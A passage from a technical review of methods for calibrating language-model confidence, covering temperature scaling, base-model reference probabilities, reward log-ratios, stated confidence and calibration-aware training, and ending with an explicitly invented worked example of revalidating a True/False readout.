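| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Temperature scaling worked well on all four models when the temperature was fitted on data that matched the test questions, but fitting it on general data made two of them worse. A temperature published for a model is therefore of little use without the questions used to fit it.

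### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Well-matched questions with known answers are often expensive to collect. Since base models tend to be well calibrated, one could instead choose the T that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, which needs no labels. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the simple version of this method leaves the tuned model underconfident, because questions on which the two models disagree push T too high. If the tuned model ranks option A first and the base model ranks option B first, no temperature can reverse the tuned model's ranking. With two options, the closest it can get is an even split, which requires an infinite T.

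Their method fits T only on questions where both models choose the same answer. These are the ECEs on MMLU, averaged over its 57 subjects:

| Tuned model | No correction | Average over option orders | T without labels | T with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.115 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

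Without labels, the method did about as well as ordinary temperature scaling did with them, though temperature scaling was fitted only on MMLU's small validation sets. The method also worked after each stage of one post-training recipe. In versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE on medical questions was 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after reinforcement learning, and the correction reduced all three to between 0.046 and 0.060.

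The base model can even come from a different family. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on the same medical questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070. The method still requires token probabilities from the closed model, and many newer closed models no longer return them.

Luo and colleagues also report higher accuracy among answers whose corrected confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. Much of that gain probably comes from the rescaling itself, because lowering all the scores leaves fewer answers above the threshold. The gain therefore isn't good evidence that the corrected scores rank answers better.

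For free-text answers, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tuned model's probabilities with the base model's. The tuned model writes the answer, the base model reads it, and the confidence is the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens. Across three models and five datasets, this lowered the ECE by an average of 43% relative to the best earlier methods that need no labels. A version that needs less compute, which learns a linear map from the tuned model's final states to the base model's, lowered it by 35%.

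The results for Llama 3.1 8B show where the method stops working:

| Questions | Tuned model's own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

On the last three datasets, the base model's scores were still far off. One likely reason is that the scores average token probabilities. If a base model gives the first token of a wrong name a probability of 10%, and each of the three tokens that complete the name 99%, the average is 77%, so even a well-calibrated base model can look overconfident on this measure.

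### Subtracting what two readings share

Log-odds and minimal pairs cancel only what affects both sides of a comparison equally, and in Gemma 4 the changes seem to differ between the two sides.

The same idea works with two opposed questions. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, mainly studied reward models, but they also looked at the next-token probabilities of Gemma models after questions such as "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" Words like "The" and "A" ranked high on many of the lists. To remove them, one can subtract the log probability after the same question with "worst":

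score(w) = ln P(w | "best") − ln P(w | "worst")

If "The" has a log probability of −1 after both questions, its score is 0. If "Love" has −3 after the first and −9 after the second, its score is 6. In the newer and larger Gemma models, the scores began to resemble the scale from "Love" to "Despair" that the study had found in reward models. This impression comes from lists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring words, so it shows little more than that the method is promising.

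Opposed questions also aren't exact opposites. In the reward models, some words, such as "depends", scored high as answers to both questions, while many others scored low on both. Subtracting one score from the other leaves both groups near zero, so the result doesn't distinguish flexible answers from useless ones.

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), used opposed questions as a check instead of subtracting them. It compared how Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B rank 82 nouns that psychologists associate with personal achievement, such as "success", or with relationships, such as "love". After positive questions, Llama ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked the relationship words higher. After negative questions, the pattern reversed. It would not have reversed if Llama simply gave achievement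 words more probability in every context. The reversal appeared in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions, so at least this difference between the two families remained after post-training.

### Answer mass, option order and wording

A minimum answer mass helps exclude readings taken where the model is about to write something else. Laubrock's limit of 30% is a convention, and no study seems to have tested which limit works best. Any fixed limit will discard some good readings, such as the ratio of "True" to "False" in the Qwen3 models. A low answer mass is therefore a good reason to insert an answer stem or to check the reading against known answers.

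Averaging over the order of the options removes a preference for a particular position or letter. Suppose a model's log-odds for the better of two answers are d + b when that answer comes first and d − b when it comes second. The average is d, which doesn't include the position effect b. Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds can give a different result. With d = 1 and b = 4, the two probabilities are 0.993 and 0.047, which average 0.52, while the average log-odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 0.73.

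In the MMLU results above, averaging over option orders cut the ECE by 27% to 41%, less than either form of temperature scaling. This would be expected if position effects cause part of the overconfidence, since averaging can't help where a model is overconfident about the same answer in every order.

Testing several wordings guards against results that depend on one phrasing. For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues built 27 positive questions by combining three adjectives, three phrases such as "of all time" and three ways of requesting a single word, and they built the negative questions the same way. The spread across wordings is as informative as the average. A single prompt would not have shown how much Laubrock's results depended on the wording.

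### Holding the prompt constant

Giving the base and tuned models the same plain prompt corrects the comparison between them but not the probabilities themselves. For answer-letter probabilities, this comparison showed that most of the tuned model's added error came from training rather than the chat template.

That division doesn't hold for other readouts. In the same study, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence in each of the four options as a percentage. The table shows the ECE of these percentages for four of the six models.

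| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.348 | 0.649 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.404 | 0.584 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.521 | 0.547 | 0.677 |

In the larger Llama model, the template did about five times as much damage as the training. In the smaller one, the training did all the damage and the template undid part of it. There is no standard correction for the template, so researchers have to measure its effect for each model and readout.

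A plain prompt puts the tuned model in a format it rarely saw during post-training, so a poor result may reflect the unfamiliar format, as Villuri and colleagues suggested for their smallest Qwen3 model. Results from a plain prompt are also weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use. Studies should report results for the tuned model both with and without its chat template.

### The ratio of new to old probability

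At the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty, as derived earlier, the log ratio of a response's new probability to its old one reveals its reward:

β · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = r(y) + a constant for the prompt

In the earlier DPO example, training turned a 60% preference among raters into probabilities of 98% and 2%. The log ratios of the two responses differ by about 4.05. Multiplying this difference by β = 0.1 gives 0.405, and σ(0.405) is about 0.60, the raters' original preference.

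The log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's measures what training rewarded rather than what the model believes. If both models give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, its log ratio is zero. A flattering falsehood whose probability rises from 0.01 in the base model to 0.05 in the tuned model has a log ratio of 1.6.

The raw ratio has a practical problem too. A junk token that rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ has a log ratio of 9.2, far more than the 0.69 of a word that rises from 0.2 to 0.4, although neither model would ever write the junk token. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models, p and q:

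½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

The word now scores 0.21 and the junk token about 0.00000005.

They tested this on a known change by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then tried eight measures on nine questions held out from training. With the fine-tuning template, the weighted ratio and three other measures put all ten words in their top ten, but the raw log ratio did not. The weighted ratio was also one of the two best measures with a different template.

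This test was an easy case. The fine-tuning was heavy, every answer was a single word, and the training was supervised, so there was no reward to recover. The weighted score also no longer equals the reward, because it depends on how common the word is.

The formula has other limits. It holds only near the optimum and with a penalty, so it doesn't apply to the many recipes that set β to zero. The old probabilities must come from the checkpoint where reward training started, which is often a fine-tuned model. The ratio also can't show where a difference came from. When Christian and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" was the word that most favoured Llama, and "Love" was near the other end of the list. Neither model had been trained from the other, and the same contrast already existed between the base models.

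Splitting the ratio into single tokens adds another difficulty. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes reward models that are trained on judgments of whole responses but score unfinished responses by summing the log ratios so far. That training includes no direct check on the partial sums.

### Confidence stated in words

One can ask the model how sure it is instead of correcting its token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that the confidence RLHF models stated in words was better calibrated than their conditional probabilities. Other studies disagreed, according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). Ni and others (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and others (2024) found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. The 2026 paper shows that which method does best can depend on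 how the measurement is made, even for the same answers.

Tan and colleagues compared stated confidence with the average probability of all the tokens in an answer, and stated confidence had a lower ECE in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Luo and colleagues compared it with the probability of the answer letter, and stated confidence did worse in three of four models and slightly better in the fourth, Llama 3 70B (0.112 against 0.129). So Tian's result still holds when stated confidence is compared with a weak measure of token probability, but often fails when it is compared with a better one.

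Recent audits are mostly unfavourable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five models with several wordings of each prompt. The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. Gemma 3 4B was right 15.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.497 for token probabilities and 0.783 for stated confidence. For some replies, a program could not extract any stated confidence.

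Stated confidence also takes few distinct values, which limits how well it can rank answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, and that the entropy of their logits separates right from wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence does.

The stated number reflects more than the token probabilities, though. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a Gemma model's activations just after its answer explained some of the variation in its stated confidence that token probabilities did not. This doesn't show whether the extra part makes the number more accurate. The stated confidence had a modest AUC of 0.71.

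Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that moving the proposed answer from the assistant's turn to the user's reduced the ECE by an average of 0.179 for confidence stated as a percentage and 0.261 for verbal labels such as "very high". As with P(True), the benefit may be smaller for answers that a model chose itself.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling is meant to restore lost variety. A user who asks for a joke about coffee five times may get the same joke each time. With verbalized sampling, the user instead asks once for five jokes and their probabilities. Even a model that always gives its most likely response should then produce different jokes, because a typical list of five jokes doesn't repeat any.

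*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as direct requests did, and raised human ratings by 25.7%. The method recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety, and more capable models gained more from it. Asking for too many answers at once lowered their quality.

The method changes only the prompt, so the model's token probabilities after a direct request remain as narrow as before. The probabilities that the model writes in its reply are a separate measure. A "0.12" beside a joke doesn't mean that the model would tell that joke in 12% of its replies, and it may or may not match how often people tell it. For opinion surveys, though, the *SimBench* results favour written percentages over token probabilities.

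### Training for calibration

Developers can also change the training. Yaldiz and colleagues modified GRPO so that the token stating the final decision no longer receives the usual reward signal. Instead, cross-entropy training pushes this token's probability toward 1 if the decision is right, and pushes the probabilities of all the options toward an even split if it is wrong. An even split doesn't favour any other option over the chosen one, so the token should still match the conclusion of the reasoning.

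Compared with ordinary GRPO, this lowered the ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.03 to 0.08, and accuracy stayed within three percentage points. But the method wouldn't produce calibrated probabilities even if it worked perfectly. If a decision is right with probability p, the average training target for its token is

p + (1 − p)/K

With two options and p = 0.7, the value is 0.85. The overstatement is predictable and doesn't change the order of the decisions, so one could subtract it afterwards.

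Jin and colleagues instead fine-tune a model on ordinary answers, with a loss adjusted to keep its predictions on other inputs spread out. When they trained on general data and tested on multiple-choice questions, the ECE fell in all four models, including the two that temperature scaling had made worse. But accuracy sometimes fell substantially too. Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, and its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. With matching labelled data, plain temperature scaling gave a lower ECE in every model and did not change accuracy.

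Training on one kind of confidence can improve others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained reasoning models to state better-calibrated confidence. It then computed an expected confidence from the token probabilities of the first digit after "0." in the stated score, using the midpoint of each digit's range. For example, if a model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "9" a probability of 0.4, its expected confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89. The AUC of this expected confidence rose from 0.836 to 0.877 on questions like those in training. On other questions, the ECE of agreement among samples fell from 0.305 to 0.182, which is still poor.

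### Revalidating one readout

Suppose a researcher wants to use a chat model's log-odds of "True" over "False" to estimate the probability that each statement in a set of geography textbooks is true. Before testing, the researcher decides how good the estimates must be for their intended use. If an editor will use them only to check the most doubtful statements first, they need to rank the statements well, and an AUC of at least 0.80 is enough. If the editor will skip every statement with an estimate of at least 95%, the probabilities themselves must also be accurate, so the ECE must be no more than 0.05.

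The next step is to collect statements with known answers that resemble the real ones. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out, the standard measures need only two things per item, a confidence score and a verdict on whether the answer is right. The researcher collects 600 affirmative and 600 negated statements, half of each true, and sets aside 200 of each kind for fitting corrections. Every reading averages the log-odds over both orders of "True" and "False" and over three wordings. These are the invented results for the 400 test statements of each kind:

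| Statements | Model and prompt | Answer mass | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Base, plain | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| | Tuned, plain | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| | Tuned, template | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Negated | Base, plain | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| | Tuned, plain | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| | Tuned, template | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The tuned model, used with its chat template, still usually ranks true affirmative statements above false ones. The 95% confidence interval for its AUC is about 0.79 to 0.87, based on 200 true and 200 false statements. The researcher can use the readout without correction to rank these statements.

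For skipping statements, the readout needs rescaling. Among the fitting statements, 50% of those with log-odds near 1 are true, as are 88% of those with log-odds near 6. The corrected log-odds should therefore be 0 at a reading of 1 and about 2 at a reading of 6, which gives b = 1 and T = 2.5. In practice, one would fit both constants to all 200 statements. A reading of 6 now corresponds to a probability of 88% instead of 99.8%, and a probability of 95% requires a reading of about 8.4. On the test statements, the ECE falls to 0.04 while the AUC stays at 0.83, so the rescaled readout passes.

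On negated statements, the tuned model's AUC of 0.55 isn't reliably better than chance. Rescaling could lower the ECE but not improve the ranking of the statements, so the researcher has to replace the readout. The base model's reading just meets the limits for both AUC and ECE. The researcher could also let the tuned model reason and count how many of 20 replies end with the answer "true". On the same test, this method reaches an AUC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.07, so it ranks the statements better but needs rescaling before its numbers can serve as probabilities. The researcher chooses it if the extra accuracy is worth generating 20 replies per statement, and repeats the whole test when the developer releases a new version of the model.
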